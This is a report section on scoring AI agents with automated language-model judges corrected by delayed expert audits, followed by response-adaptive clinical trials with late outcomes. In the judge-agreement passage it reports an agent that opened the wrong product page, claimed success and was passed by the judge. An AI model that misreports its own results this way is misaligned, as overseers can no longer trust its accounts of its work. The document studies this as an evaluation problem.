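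The index must also include the type of task. *Where Do AI Coding Agents Fail?* (2026) analyzed 33,596 pull requests by five agents and found merge rates from 43 percent for Copilot to 83 percent for OpenAI Codex. Merge rates were 84 percent for documentation and 55 percent for performance improvements, so part of the difference between agents may reflect the work people gave them.

A merge is an imperfect verdict. *Why Are Agentic Pull Requests Merged or Rejected?* (2026) inspected 717 agent pull requests by hand and concluded that the outcome alone is not enough to judge an agent's performance. The work may have become acceptable only after reviewers gave feedback or people changed the code directly, and a project may reject good work for reasons other than its quality. In *Merged, Not Measured*, nine of 30 merged fixes brought no significant speedup or made the software slower. A company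 that trained its index on merges would learn to predict what maintainers merge, which may differ from what its own experts would accept.

There appears to be no comparable evidence on whether milestones predict expert acceptance. Milestones would be most useful for tasks that take an agent days, because tests of the finished work come too late to guide choices during the run. In the running example, most of the delay comes after the run, so signals from the finished trajectory arrive early enough.

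## Correcting an automated judge with late expert audits

An automated judge is a language model that reads a finished trajectory and scores it within minutes, which gives an early signal on almost any kind of work. Like test results, its scores can rank the arms wrongly. In March 2026, Ao and colleagues published a method that uses expert audits to measure the judge's errors on each arm and correct for them. Unlike the Gaussian models in the last section, this method needs no records on earlier arms.

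Each round has four steps:

1. The learner picks an arm, which produces a trajectory on a randomly drawn task.
2. The judge immediately gives the trajectory a score between 0 and 1.
3. The learner sets an audit probability, which may depend on the arm, the task and the score, and decides at random whether to request an audit.
4. If it requests one, the expert's verdict arrives some rounds later.

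This is a best-arm identification problem, in which δ is the largest probability of error that the company will accept. The learner chooses files to audit based on what they would reveal about the arms, whereas the queue rules described earlier choose files based on the errors that a review would fix.

### Two ways to pick the wrong arm

Suppose a judge passes or fails 1,000 trajectories from each of arms 1 and 2.

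| | Arm 1 | Arm 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Judge passes | 600 | 800 |
| Of these, experts would accept | 580 | 500 |
| Judge fails | 400 | 200 |
| Of these, experts would accept | 120 | 100 |
| Judge's pass rate | 0.60 | 0.80 |
| True acceptance rate | 0.70 | 0.60 |

The judge understates arm 1 by 0.10 and overstates arm 2 by 0.20. After a million scores the averages would still be 0.60 and 0.80, so the company would become more confident in the wrong arm. The same error on both arms would have left their order unchanged.

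No other use of the scores can solve this. Ao and colleagues prove it with two arms, each scoring 0 half the time and 1 half the time. The true outcomes are 0.2 and 1.0 on one arm, for a mean of 0.6, and 0 and 0.8 on the other, for a mean of 0.4. Swapping the arms changes which one is better but does not change the distribution of scores. Any rule that uses only scores must therefore choose the worse arm at least half the time in one of the two cases.

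Averaging only the audited trajectories can also mislead. Suppose the company audits half of the judge's fails but only a tenth of its passes. On arm 1, it audits 200 fails and 60 passes, and experts accept 60 of the fails and 58 of the passes, or 45 percent overall. On arm 2, it audits 100 fails and 80 passes, and experts accept 50 of each, or 56 percent overall. Arm 2 looks better again, this time because the audits overrepresent the trajectories that the judge failed, and more audits at the same rates would not correct this.

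### Weighting the residuals

The method starts from the judge's average and adds a correction. The residual of an audited trajectory is the expert's verdict minus the judge's score. For an arm with N trajectories, the estimate is

mean judge score + (1/N) × the sum of (residual / audit probability) over audited trajectories

On arm 1, experts reject 2 of the 60 audited passes. Each has a residual of −1, which becomes −10 when divided by the audit probability of 0.1. Experts accept 60 of the audited fails, and each adds 1/0.5 = 2. The sum is −20 + 120 = 100, so the correction is 0.10 and the estimate is 0.60 + 0.10 = 0.70. On arm 2, 30 rejected passes contribute −300 and 50 accepted fails contribute +100, so the correction is −0.20 and the estimate is 0.60. Both estimates match the true rates.

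This is the importance weighting that Exp3 uses, applied to audits instead of arms. The company sets the audit probabilities itself, so it doesn't have to estimate them, as it would to correct for censored verdicts. As with Exp3, it must make each decision at random and record the probability when it does. Every kind of trajectory must also have at least a minimum chance πmin of being audited, because the judge's errors on a kind that is never audited would not be found.

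### Where audits are most useful

The weighted estimate is right on average, but it can be noisy. The variance that each trajectory contributes is

variance of the verdicts + the average of residual² × (1/audit probability − 1)

In the example, this is 0.51 for arm 1 and 3.04 for arm 2. Most of arm 2's figure comes from the 300 passes that experts would reject, because the company audits only a tenth of them and each one it finds counts ten times.

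For a fixed number of audits, Ao and colleagues show that the variance is lowest when the audit probability is proportional to the residual's spread, meaning the square root of the average squared residual among similar trajectories. For arm 1, the spread is 0.18 among passes and 0.55 among fails, so the audit rate should be three times as high for fails. For arm 2, the spreads are 0.61 and 0.71, so the rates should be nearly equal. Auditing 17 percent of arm 2's passes and 20 percent of its fails would take the same 180 audits and lower the variance from 3.04 to 2.05.

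The learner has to estimate these spreads from earlier audits. One simulation used two groups of trajectories, one with five times the residual variance of the other. Auditing each group at a rate proportional to its true spread cut costs by 21 percent compared with a uniform rate. With estimated spreads, the saving was 8 percent.

The formula also shows that, if the company audits at random, the corrected estimate is more precise than a plain average of the audits only when the average squared residual is smaller than the variance of the verdicts. With pass-or-fail scores and an acceptance rate of 70 percent, this means the judge must disagree with experts on fewer than 21 percent of trajectories. If it disagreed on 3 percent and the company audited a tenth of trajectories, the variance would be 0.48, compared with 2.10 for the audits alone, and the company would need less than a quarter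 as many trajectories for the same precision. The judge in the example disagrees with experts on 40 percent of arm 2's trajectories, so the company would get a more precise estimate for that arm from the audits alone.

### Intervals that allow stopping at any time

An ordinary 95 percent confidence interval has a 5 percent chance of missing the true value at one sample size chosen in advance. A learner that recalculates the interval after every trajectory, and stops as soon as two arms' intervals no longer overlap, has many chances to be misled. A confidence sequence is a series of wider intervals that, with probability at least 1 − δ, all contain the true value, however long the series runs, so the learner can stop at any time without losing that guarantee.

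PP-LUCB, the algorithm by Ao and colleagues, uses these intervals as follows:

1. It finds the leader, the arm with the highest estimate.
2. It finds the challenger, the arm with the highest upper limit among the others.
3. It runs one trajectory from each, gets both scores and decides on audits.
4. It stops when the leader's lower limit is above every other arm's upper limit.

If all the intervals contain the true rates, the arm the method selects must be the best. The method's name combines "prediction-powered" with "lower and upper confidence bound". Prediction-powered estimates use a few verified outcomes to correct a model's predictions.

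The interval for the residuals extends on each side by

1.7/(πmin√N) × √(ln ln(2N/πmin²) + 0.72 ln(5.2/α))

where α is the part of the allowed error assigned to this interval. A narrower term covers the judge's average. With two arms, δ = 0.05, πmin = 0.1 and 2,000 trajectories per arm, the half-width is about 1.0. Acceptance rates lie between 0 and 1, so this interval is useless even without delay. Narrowing it to the 0.05 needed to separate arms 1 and 2 would take over 800,000 trajectories per arm. The formula is so cautious because it allows for every audited residual being as large as possible, which is 10 after weighting.

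Intervals that adapt to the observed residuals could be much narrower. *Anytime-Valid Empirical Likelihood Inference from LLM Annotations with Adaptive Human Auditing* (November 2026) builds confidence sequences from empirical likelihood, which uses the shape of the observed data. It also combines several judges and keeps the long-run share of audited cases within a budget. PP-LUCB assumes an endless stream of tasks from one distribution. For a company that compares its agents on a fixed set of test tasks, the method in *Valid Best-Model Identification for LLM Evaluation via Low-Rank Factorization* (2026) may fit better, because it samples from a finite dataset without replacement.

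### What pending audits add

When audits are late, the judge's average is still up to date and only the correction lags behind. PP-LUCB leaves pending residuals out of the sum but still counts their trajectories in N. Each missing residual lies between −1 and 1, so after weighting it is at most 1/πmin in size. With P audits pending on an arm, the missing part of the correction is at most

P / (πmin × N)

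and the interval widens by this amount on each side. This is similar to how OPSE fills in missing verdicts with 0 and 1.

With N = 200, P = 20 and πmin = 0.1, the widening is 20/(0.1 × 200) = 1, so the interval does not constrain the acceptance rate. This is correct if the company audits a uniform tenth of its trajectories, because it would have requested only about 20 audits and none would have come back. With N = 2,000 and 20 audits still pending, the widening is 0.1.

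In the running example, with an even split and a uniform audit rate of 10 percent, each arm would end with 500 trajectories, 50 of them from the last ten working days. About five audits per arm would be pending, so the widening would be 5/(0.1 × 500) = 0.1, as large as the gap between arms 1 and 2. Every audit returns within ten working days, so the company could avoid this widening by calculating the estimates only from trajectories older than that. Using 450 trajectories instead of 500 would make the interval only about 5 percent wider.

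The widened interval is valid even if rejections take longer to return than acceptances, because the proof assumes nothing about the delays. It gives little protection against lost audits, though. If reviewers never returned 5 percent of a uniform sample, the widening would never fall below 0.05 on each side, and PP-LUCB might never separate arms that are 0.1 apart.

Ao and colleagues also bound how long delayed audits can postpone the decision. If the learner never runs for more than Tmax rounds, then with probability at least 1 − η it stops at most d* rounds later than it would if audits came back immediately. Here d* is a delay that any one audit exceeds with probability at most η/Tmax. For the company's fixed delay, d* is 200 rounds, or ten working days. If delays were exponential with the same mean, Tmax were 2,000 and η were 0.05, d* would be 200 × ln(40,000), or about 2,119 rounds,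 which is longer than the project.

This bound requires more assumptions than the interval does. The delay must be unrelated to the verdict, given what the learner could see when it requested the audit, and the company must have a limit on how often delays exceed any given length. The proof also compares two runs with the same choices of arms and audits, although a learner with late audits would often choose differently. The proof seems to require the learner to check its earlier record too, because newer audits would still be pending and would widen a fresh interval.

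### Results in experiments

The main simulation happens to use the running example's acceptance rates. A judge score costs 1 unit and an audit costs 20. Auditing in proportion to the residual's spread cost 809 units on average, compared with 1,552 for auditing at a uniform rate, with similar accuracy. The judge's scores had the same upward bias on every arm, so the simulation shows how much better-placed audits save but hardly tests the correction for bias that differs by arm.

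The cost figures also don't fit the intervals in the theorem. At 1 unit per score, 809 units cover at most 809 trajectories. Even if all of them came from one arm and experts audited every one, the residual half-width would be about 0.16, too wide to separate arms 0.1 apart. The experiments therefore seem to have used narrower intervals than the ones Ao and colleagues proved valid.

The other tests used real language models.

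| Test | Arms | Gap between the best two | Correct choices |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics problems with delayed audits | 2 | 0.93 | 60 of 60 |
| Support tickets | 3 | 0.17 | 40 of 40 |
| Ticket routing, prompt and model | 6 | About 0.015 between the top two groups | 75–85%, for the best group |
| MT-Bench conversations | 6 | Small | 32% |

In the first test, delays added a median of 0 to 3 rounds. But one model answered every problem correctly and the other only about 7 percent, so almost any method would have found the better one. The delays were also shorter than the 200 rounds in the running example. They ran up to 10 rounds in one version, averaged about 2 in another, and had a long tail cut off at 50 in the third. Auditing by spread was no better than auditing at a fixed rate. It took 97 rounds on average and audited 40 percent of trajectories, while a fixed rate of about a third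 took 93 rounds.

The ticket test is also easier than it looks. All three configurations classified tickets about equally well, and the gap of 0.17 came from a penalty for long responses. Response length can be measured without an expert. In both tests, the judge's prompt included the correct answer, which a judge of real agent work would not have.

MT-Bench, a set of conversations in which people compared two models' answers, is closer to expert review because the judge had no answer key and the best models were similar in quality. Accuracy rose from 20 percent when 5 percent of cases were audited to 45 percent when half were, compared with 17 percent for guessing. None of the 40 runs met the stopping condition within 200 rounds, so the 32 percent applies to the leader after 200 rounds and doesn't contradict the guarantee.

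The cost ratio of 20 comes from the low prices mentioned earlier, $0.01 for a score and $0.20 for an audit. In a simplified model by Ao and colleagues, the best audit rate is the square root of the ratio of score price to audit price, multiplied by the residual's spread relative to the score's. If the spreads are equal, the best rate is 22 percent at these prices and 1 percent if an audit costs $100 instead. But each new score also requires a new trajectory. If running and scoring one cost $5, a $100 audit would again cost 20 times as much.

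### How often judges agree with experts

Whether a company needs the correction depends on how often its judge disagrees with its experts on each arm. If a pass-or-fail judge disagrees on fewer than 5 percent of each arm's trajectories, it shifts each arm's pass rate by less than 0.05, so it can't reverse the order of two arms whose rates are 0.1 apart. A judge that disagrees on 10 percent can reverse their order.

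*AgentRewardBench* (Lù, Kazemnejad and colleagues, 2025) compared 12 automated judges with experts on 1,302 trajectories of agents using websites. No judge had a precision above 70 percent, so the experts considered at least 30 percent of the trajectories each judge passed to be failures. When two experts labeled the same trajectories, they agreed on 89 percent of them. The table shows success rates on WebArena, one of the five sets of tasks, with GPT-4o as the judge.

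| Agent | Experts | Judge | Overstated by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 55.1% | 64.1% | 9.0 points |
| GPT-4o | 42.3% | 50.0% | 7.7 points |
| Qwen2.5-VL | 33.3% | 52.6% | 19.3 points |
| Llama 3.3 | 22.4% | 27.6% | 5.2 points |

The judge ranked Qwen2.5-VL above GPT-4o, but the experts ranked GPT-4o higher. This is the bias that Ao and colleagues warn about, though the percentages imply only about 78 tasks per agent. The rankings differed partly because judges tended to accept the agent's own account. In one case, Qwen2.5-VL opened the wrong product page and described it as the right one, and the judge marked the task as a success. An agent that often wrongly claims success would gain more from such a judge than one that reports its failures.

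The experts' labels also contain errors. *The Art of Building Verifiers for Computer Use Agents* (2026) reports that an expert rechecked 30 of the trajectories labeled successful in that dataset and found that eight were failures.

Newer judges do much better on some tasks. In *CUA-Universe* (2026), which tests agents that operate desktop applications, the judge agreed with human annotators on 97 percent of trajectories. Of 480 accepted trajectories, 475 were full successes and none was a complete failure. Of 480 rejected trajectories, 25 were full successes. *LPS-Bench* (2026), a safety benchmark, reports 96 percent agreement on 210 trajectories, after leaving out six on which its two annotators disagreed. Excluding such cases makes a judge look better, since they are probably the hardest.

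Many of the highest agreement figures are for single criteria rather than whole trajectories. The automated grader in *MKA* (2026) agreed with people on 96.2 percent of the criteria for professional work, while the people agreed with one another on 99.8 percent. *iPrefBench* (2026) reports 95.7 percent for agents on mobile phones, and *Continual Learning Exam* (2026) reports 96.9 percent on 732 items from 60 submissions. With about 12 items per submission, the judge in the last study would get every item right on only about two thirds of submissions if its errors were independent. An expert who accepts or rejects a whole piece of work also has to weigh the criteria against one another, and the experts in *GDPval* agreed far less often on whole pieces of work.

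Automated judges agree with people less on research reports. *ResearchRubrics* (2025) found Macro-F1 scores of 0.72 to 0.76, at least 12 to 17 points below the best agreement between people. Macro-F1 is a measure of accuracy that gives passes and fails equal weight.

Agreement on individual steps varies widely. It is often reported as Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for agreement no better than chance and 1 for perfect agreement. *ClawTrack* (2026) reports 0.85 between its judge and experts who scored 50 sampled turns with the same detailed rubrics, close to the 0.87 among the experts. In *On the Behavioral Traits of LLM Agents* (2026), where a model labeled the kind of behavior in each step, kappa was between 0.11 and 0.43 for grounding, retrieval, reasoning and planning, though the sample was only eight trajectories. *OSWorld-Pro* (2026) notes that long records are hard to judge because each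 step depends on earlier ones, sometimes across hundreds of steps.

In most of these studies, people checked the work against criteria written for the benchmark. *MM-ToolSandBox* (2026) deliberately gave annotators exactly the same information as the judge, which isolates errors of judgment. But a company's experts may reject work for reasons that no rubric lists. The reference labels also depend on who provides them. *Benchmarking LLM Judges for Mobile Agent Evaluation* (2026) used graduate students, who agreed with one another on 88 percent of labels before discussing the rest.

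A judge's bias can also change when the company replaces the underlying model. In *iOSWorld* (2026), the main judge's errors on 128 phone-agent trajectories were almost balanced, with 79 criteria scored too leniently and 69 too strictly, but GPT-5.4 was too strict when it judged the same trajectories. Changing judges during a project would not bias the corrected estimate, because each audit is compared with the score its own trajectory received. But the learner would have to measure the residual's spread again before it could allocate audits well.

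## Response-adaptive clinical trials with delayed outcomes

A learner that stops while audits are pending needs a rule for using the results that arrive later. Clinical trials have the same problem, because some patients' outcomes are still unknown when a trial stops. Medical statisticians have studied this problem for decades, along with Thompson's original problem of how to allocate patients during a trial.

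Most trials assign patients to treatments with fixed probabilities, usually equal ones. In response-adaptive randomization (RAR), the probabilities change as outcomes arrive, usually in favor of the treatment that is doing better. The aims are to treat the patients in the trial well and to learn which treatment works, so that later patients benefit. These aims can conflict, because a reliable comparison needs enough patients on the worse treatment.

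*Response-adaptive randomization in clinical trials* (Robertson, Lee and colleagues, 2020) notes that trials rarely use response-adaptive randomisation, although Thompson sampling, one form of it, is popular in machine learning. *Response adaptive randomisation in clinical trials* (Wilson, Julious and colleagues, 2025) found only 65 trials up to October 2023 that had planned to use it. Late outcomes are one of the main obstacles to its use.

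### Outcome time and recruitment time

Suppose a trial recruits 200 patients at 4 a week, which takes 50 weeks. If each outcome takes a year to observe, the last patient enters before the first outcome is known, so the trial cannot adapt. If each outcome takes 28 days, about 16 patients are awaiting outcomes at any time, and the trial can adapt for all but the first 16.

Hampson and Jennison, in *Group sequential tests for delayed responses* (2013), measure the effect of delay by the ratio

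r = time to observe the outcome / time to recruit all the patients

If patients enter at a steady rate, a share r of them enter before the first outcome arrives, and a share 1 − r of the outcomes are known when recruitment ends. The table applies this to the 200 patients. For the last column, the treatments succeed in 35 and 25 percent of patients, and every patient who enters after the first outcome gets the better treatment, which no real design could achieve.

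| Outcome time | Ratio r | Patients waiting | Outcomes in when recruitment ends | Most extra successes over equal allocation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 28 days | 0.08 | 16 | 92% | 9.2 |
| 56 days | 0.16 | 32 | 84% | 8.4 |
| 20 weeks | 0.40 | 80 | 60% | 6.0 |
| 26 weeks | 0.52 | 104 | 48% | 4.8 |
| 1 year | 1.04 | All 200 | None | 0 |

The median outcome time in the trials that Wilson and colleagues reviewed was 56 days. The company in the running example has a ratio of 200/2,000, or 0.1.

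For a given number of patients, faster recruitment raises the ratio. Recruiting 8 patients a week instead of 4 would leave 32 waiting for a 28-day outcome instead of 16. Hampson and Jennison cite a trial plan in which halving the recruitment rate and measuring the outcome at 12 weeks instead of 26 cut the number waiting from 208 to 48. Slower recruitment also makes the trial longer.

Administrative work adds to the delay. *Generalisations of a Bayesian decision-theoretic randomisation procedure and the impact of delayed responses* points out that a delay in recording outcomes or changing the randomization probabilities is as harmful as a longer wait to observe the outcomes. Robertson and colleagues report that British trials often outsource randomization to companies that charge for each change to the probabilities and pause randomization while making it.

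### Play-the-winner and the randomized urn

The simplest adaptive rule is play-the-winner, which Robbins proposed in 1952 and Zelen developed in 1969. The next patient gets the same treatment after a success and the other treatment after a failure. Each outcome must be known before the next patient enters, so with a 28-day outcome, a trial of 200 patients would take about 800 weeks, or more than 15 years. Doctors can also predict the next assignment, which could influence whom they enroll.

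Wei and Durham's randomized play-the-winner rule of 1978 removes both problems. An urn starts with, say, one ball for each treatment. For each patient, the trial staff draw a ball, assign that treatment and put the ball back. When a patient's outcome arrives, they add a ball for that patient's treatment if it was a success, or for the other treatment if it was a failure. Suppose the first ten outcomes are four successes and one failure on A, and two successes and three failures on B. The urn then holds 1 + 4 + 3 = 8 balls for A and 1 + 2 + 1 = 4 for B, so the next patient gets A with probability two thirds.

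Late outcomes require no change to the rule, because staff can add each ball when its outcome arrives. In the 200-patient trial with a 28-day outcome, the first 16 or so patients would be assigned to treatments at even odds.

In the long run, the share of patients on treatment A approaches

failure rate of B / (failure rate of A + failure rate of B)

With success rates of 35 and 25 percent, the urn assigns about 54 percent of patients to the better treatment, which is the worse treatment's failure rate divided by the sum of both failure rates (0.75/1.40). In a trial of 200 patients, only about 14 more would get the better treatment than the worse one. In a small trial, however, the allocation can become very unbalanced.

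### The ECMO trial

A 1985 trial of extracorporeal membrane oxygenation (ECMO), which adds oxygen to the blood outside the body, used the randomized urn to assign treatments to newborn babies with severe respiratory failure. All eleven babies who received ECMO survived, and the one who received the conventional treatment died.

The urn starts with one ball for each treatment. After one baby survives on ECMO and one dies on the conventional treatment, it holds three ECMO balls and one conventional ball. Each further survivor on ECMO raises the odds that the next baby will get ECMO. This was a good result for the babies, but only one received the conventional treatment, and that one death is very little evidence of how often the treatment fails. An exact 95 percent confidence interval for its death rate runs from 2.5 to 100 percent. If the treatments were equally good and one of the 12 babies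 was going to die, the chance that it would be the only baby on the conventional treatment is 1 in 12, by a simple calculation that ignores the urn.

The result persuaded so few people that researchers ran a second ECMO trial with fixed randomization. Critics still cite the first trial as the main example against response-adaptive randomization (RAR). Robertson and colleagues reply that it shows the danger of using one particular rule in a tiny trial. In 1994, a trial of fluoxetine for depression used the same urn but began with a burn-in, an initial period of equal randomization that guaranteed a reasonable number of control patients. It also updated the urn with a response that doctors could observe sooner than the final outcome. Burn-ins are now standard, and 88 percent of the trials reviewed by Wilson and colleagues planned one. About half also restricted how far the randomization probabilities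 could move.

### Biased coins and Bayesian allocation

Later designs start from a target for the share of patients on each treatment. Neyman allocation gives the best chance of detecting a real difference (the most power) for a given number of patients. It makes each treatment's share proportional to the standard deviation of its outcomes. With success rates of 70 and 60 percent, it assigns 48 percent of patients to the better treatment, because results on the worse one vary more. In 2001 Rosenberger and others derived a target that minimizes the expected number of failures for a fixed level of power. It makes the shares proportional to the square roots of the success rates, which assigns 52 percent of patients to the better treatment in the same example.

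The true success rates are unknown, so the trial has to estimate them as it goes. The doubly adaptive biased coin design compares the estimated target for treatment A, ρ, with A's actual share of patients so far, x. The next patient gets A with probability

ρ(ρ/x)^γ / [ρ(ρ/x)^γ + (1 − ρ)((1 − ρ)/(1 − x))^γ]

where γ sets how strongly the design corrects deviations from the target. If γ is 2 and the target is 52 percent, the probability is 56 percent when half the patients so far have had A, and 44 percent when 56 percent have. Late outcomes affect only ρ, since the trial always knows which treatments it has assigned. Hu and others analyzed this case in 2008.

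Bayesian designs assign treatments using the probability that A is better than B, given the outcomes so far. Thompson sampling assigns A with that probability. In 2007, Thall and Wathen proposed a more cautious version that raises the probabilities for A and B to a power c and rescales them to add up to 1. If A is better with probability 0.9, the next patient gets A with probability 0.9 when c is 1 and 0.75 when c is ½. *A Bayesian adaptive design for biomarker trials with linked treatments* notes that this approach handles fixed delays naturally, since the calculation includes only patients whose outcomes are in.

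Robertson and colleagues simulated 10,000 trials of 200 patients for each method, with success rates of 35 and 25 percent and immediate outcomes.

| Method | Extra patients on the better treatment, average | Middle 95 percent of trials | More than 20 extra on the worse treatment | Successes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal randomization | 0 | −28 to 28 | 7% | 60 |
| Randomized urn | 14 | −16 to 44 | 1% | 61 |
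| Doubly adaptive biased coin | 17 | −10 to 46 | 0.3% | 61 |
| Thall and Wathen, c = ½ | 74 | −90 to 174 | 9% | 64 |
| Thompson sampling | 95 | −182 to 190 | 14% | 65 |
| Best treatment for everyone | 200 | 200 | 0 | 70 |

The urn and the biased coin are safe partly because they have so little effect, adding about one success in 200 patients. Thompson sampling adds five, but in about one trial in seven it assigns many more patients to the worse treatment. These figures are for immediate outcomes. With a 26-week outcome, even a perfect rule could add fewer than five successes.

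### What remains valid under delay

Bai, Hu and Rosenberger gave the first theory of delayed outcomes for urn designs in 2002, and later work extended it to biased coin designs. As a trial grows, the share of patients assigned to each treatment approaches the same target as it would with immediate outcomes, and varies around that target by the same amount. Standard tests at the end of the trial also remain valid for these designs.

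*Adaptive Allocation Theory in Clinical Trials* explains why delay can make no difference in the limit. In a trial of n patients, the number on each treatment varies by chance by an amount of order √n, which outweighs the effect of delay if the number of missing outcomes grows more slowly than √n. This condition holds if the chance that an outcome is still missing falls fast enough as more patients enter. For example, if patients arrive at random at 4 a week and outcome times are exponential with a mean of four weeks, the chance that an outcome is still missing when the ℓth later patient enters is (4/4.25)^ℓ, or about 5 percent after 50 patients.

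Sixteen missing outcomes hardly matter in a trial of 20,000 patients, where √n is about 141. With 200 patients, √n is about 14, so the missing outcomes are as large as the chance variation. The limit theorems assume they are much smaller, and so give little assurance for a trial of this size. Simulations of urn and biased-coin designs are more useful. According to Robertson and colleagues, they show that delay has almost no effect on power as long as more than 60 percent of the outcomes are in when recruitment ends, which means r below 0.4 if recruitment is steady.

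That rule of thumb concerns statistical power and understates the loss to patients in the trial. With r just under 0.4, nearly 80 of the 200 patients enter before any outcome is known. *A simulation study for comparing testing statistics in response-adaptive randomization* reports, without showing the results, that random delays make the allocation less extreme and more variable.

The theory also assumes that an outcome's delay is independent of the outcome itself. *Efficient Response-Adaptive Randomization for Multi-arm Trials with Prioritized Composite Endpoints*, from August 2026, keeps this assumption and extends the limit results to trials with several treatments and ranked outcomes, such as death first and symptoms second. Delay distributions may differ between treatments, but each must have a finite mean.

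In some trials, the delay also depends on the patient. *Covariate-Adjusted Response-Adaptive Design with Delayed Outcomes* (2025) describes a Tanzanian trial of cash payments to help people with HIV stay in care. Patients were due for a viral load test after six months, and how late they took it varied with both treatment and sex. The paper develops a design for such delays.

Real trials also recruit patients and report outcomes in groups. *Group Efficient Randomized-Adaptive Designs with Delayed and Missing Responses* (2026) adapts a biased-coin design to such trials. Each simulated trial first assigns 10 patients to each of two treatments, then assigns the other 180 in groups that average 10. Some outcomes are late or missing.

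### Patients in the pipeline

Late outcomes also complicate stopping a trial early. In a group-sequential trial, researchers analyze the results at a few planned points and stop early if the results are clear enough. Standard designs assume immediate outcomes, but when recruitment stops, some patients have usually started treatment but have no outcome yet. In the stroke trial ASCLEPIOS, the monitoring board recommended closing recruitment after 140 outcomes, when another 89 patients had incomplete records.

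Outcomes that arrive after a trial stops can make its conclusion unclear. Hampson and Jennison give the example of a cholesterol trial that stops when its test statistic reaches 2.4, above the stopping boundary of 2.3. The outcomes of 16 patients are still pending, and when they arrive, the statistic falls to 2.1. A standard design has no rule for deciding whether the treatment has passed.

Hampson and Jennison's design settles this in advance by separating the decision to stop recruiting from the decision about the treatment:

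1. At each interim analysis, the trial stops recruiting if the statistic is above an upper boundary or below a lower one.
2. It then waits for every pipeline outcome.
3. It compares the statistic for all the patients with a single decision boundary and accepts or rejects the treatment.

Calculating all the boundaries together gives the whole procedure the intended error rates. The decision boundary lies somewhat below the upper stopping boundary, so a result still counts as positive after a small fall in the statistic, as in the cholesterol trial.

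In one worked example, a trial recruits 4 patients a week, up to 96, and measures each patient's outcome after four weeks. Recruitment may stop early once 28 or 54 outcomes are known. The decision then waits for the outcomes of the 16 patients already recruited, which bring the total to 44 or 70. A trial with no early stopping would need 86 patients. For a moderate effect, the expected number is about 70 with immediate outcomes and 78 with the four-week delay, so the delay removes about half of the saving. The chance that the last 16 outcomes reverse the direction of the result when recruitment stopped is never above 1 percent.

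Averaged over a range of effects, a design with three analyses needs 30 percent fewer patients when r is 0 and 22 percent fewer when r is 0.1. By r = 0.25, the saving has fallen by about half. One reason is that many patients have already entered by the first analysis. In an example that recruits one patient a day and needs 120 days to measure and clean each outcome, 176 patients have joined by the first analysis, but only 56 have outcomes ready. The other reason is that pipeline patients rarely change the decision, so they make the trial larger without adding much power.

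Pipeline patients matter more when the first result is close to the boundary. In a two-stage design with r = 0.3 and a treatment that has no effect, they prevent a false positive 54 percent of the time if the first result lands exactly on the upper boundary.

*Evaluating the impact of outcome delay on the efficiency of two-arm group-sequential trials* (2023) reports that trial planners commonly assume immediate outcomes and don't typically use Hampson and Jennison's solution for delayed ones. A tutorial with software, *Design and analysis of group sequential trials* (2025), covers delayed outcomes together with earlier measurements on the same patients.

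The same problem affects trials that use an interim analysis to recalculate how many patients they need. *Evaluating the Impact of Outcome Delay on the Efficiency of Sample Size Re-Estimation*, from September 2026, simulates a trial designed to recruit 202 patients over 24 months and to reassess that number using the first 70. At a steady recruitment rate, the 70th patient joins in the ninth month. If the outcome takes a year to observe, the data on all 70 are ready after about 20 months, when about 171 patients have already joined. If it takes 16 months, recruitment ends before the analysis.

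### Whether to experiment at all

A group-sequential test controls error rates but doesn't account for whether the answer is worth the cost of the trial. In *A Bayesian decision-theoretic model of sequential experimentation with delayed response*, Chick, Forster and Pertile (2017) choose the plan that maximizes the expected benefit of adopting the right treatment minus the cost of the trial. The best plan depends on the length of the delay and on the prior mean, which is the planners' pre-trial estimate of how much better the new treatment is.

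If the prior mean is strongly positive or negative, a trial is unlikely to change the decision, so it is best not to run one. If the prior mean is near the point where the treatments are equally worthwhile, the best plan is a sequential trial, which recruits until the evidence crosses a boundary, then waits for the remaining outcomes before deciding. For prior means in between, a trial of fixed size is best. For example, if 16 patients are recruited before the first outcome arrives, a trial worth running for only 12 patients finishes recruiting before it has any outcomes to adapt to.

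Chick, Forster and Pertile (2015) applied an earlier version of the model to data from a trial of drug-coated and bare metal stents, which hold arteries open. By their own measure of benefit minus cost, the model did better than the alternative designs. It also did well at picking the right stent, which is a fairer test because the other designs are not meant to maximize benefit minus cost.

### Predicting outcomes in I-SPY 2

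A trial can also use early measurements to reduce the effect of delay on allocation. I-SPY 2 tests drugs that patients with breast cancer receive before surgery. Its outcome is pathologic complete response, meaning that the tissue removed in surgery contains no invasive cancer. This is known only after surgery, about six months after treatment starts, but MRI scans during treatment show how the tumor's volume is changing.

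A statistical model uses the scans to estimate the chance of a complete response for each patient who has not had surgery. Suppose 10 patients on a drug have had surgery, with 4 complete responses, and 10 are waiting. If the model estimates a 60 percent chance for five of those waiting and 20 percent for the other five, the expected number of further responses is four. The model has to account for the uncertainty in this prediction, for instance by simulating the missing results many times. The trial uses the predictions to help calculate the probability that each drug is the best for a given type of tumor, and allocates patients based on that probability. When a patient's surgery result arrives, it replaces the prediction for that patient.

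The scans therefore don't have to meet Prentice's criterion, because they replace the final outcome only temporarily. But if a drug shrank tumors without raising the rate of complete responses, the model could assign too many patients to it for several months.

Robertson and colleagues report that I-SPY 2 calculates its probabilities separately for different biomarker signatures, and that drugs can "graduate" or drop out while new ones enter. They consider this flow of drugs the trial's main feature, more than its adaptive allocation. Apparently no one has published a comparison of how the trial would have allocated patients with and without the scans, so the benefit of the imaging is unknown.

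A related design gives some patients a second treatment before surgery. The simulations in *Bayesian adaptive randomization in the I-SPY2 sequential multiple assignment randomized trial* include a case in which the initial treatment with the best early response rate is not part of the best overall sequence. In that case, an allocation rule based only on first-stage results would favor the wrong treatment.

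### The dispute over power

In *Outcome-Adaptive Randomization*, Korn and Freidlin (2010) compared an adaptive design with fixed allocation in trials of a new treatment against a control. They found that the adaptive design had no benefit over equal allocation. If the prospect of getting the new treatment would attract many more patients, they recommended randomly assigning patients in a fixed 2:1 ratio favoring the new treatment.

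In *A historical note*, Zhu, Rosenberger and colleagues (2026) published a reply to Korn and Freidlin that was written at the time but missed the journal's deadline. They object that Korn and Freidlin tested only Thall and Wathen's method. In their simulations, they include Hu and Zhang's biased coin and compare the designs at equal power. The success rates in their table are 20 percent for the control and 35 percent for the new treatment.

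| Allocation | Patients for 80 percent power | Share on control | Expected failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal | 219 | 50% | 159 |
| Fixed 2:1 | 240 | 33% | 168 |
| Thall and Wathen | 218 | 32% | 152 |
| Hu and Zhang | 210 | 43% | 150 |

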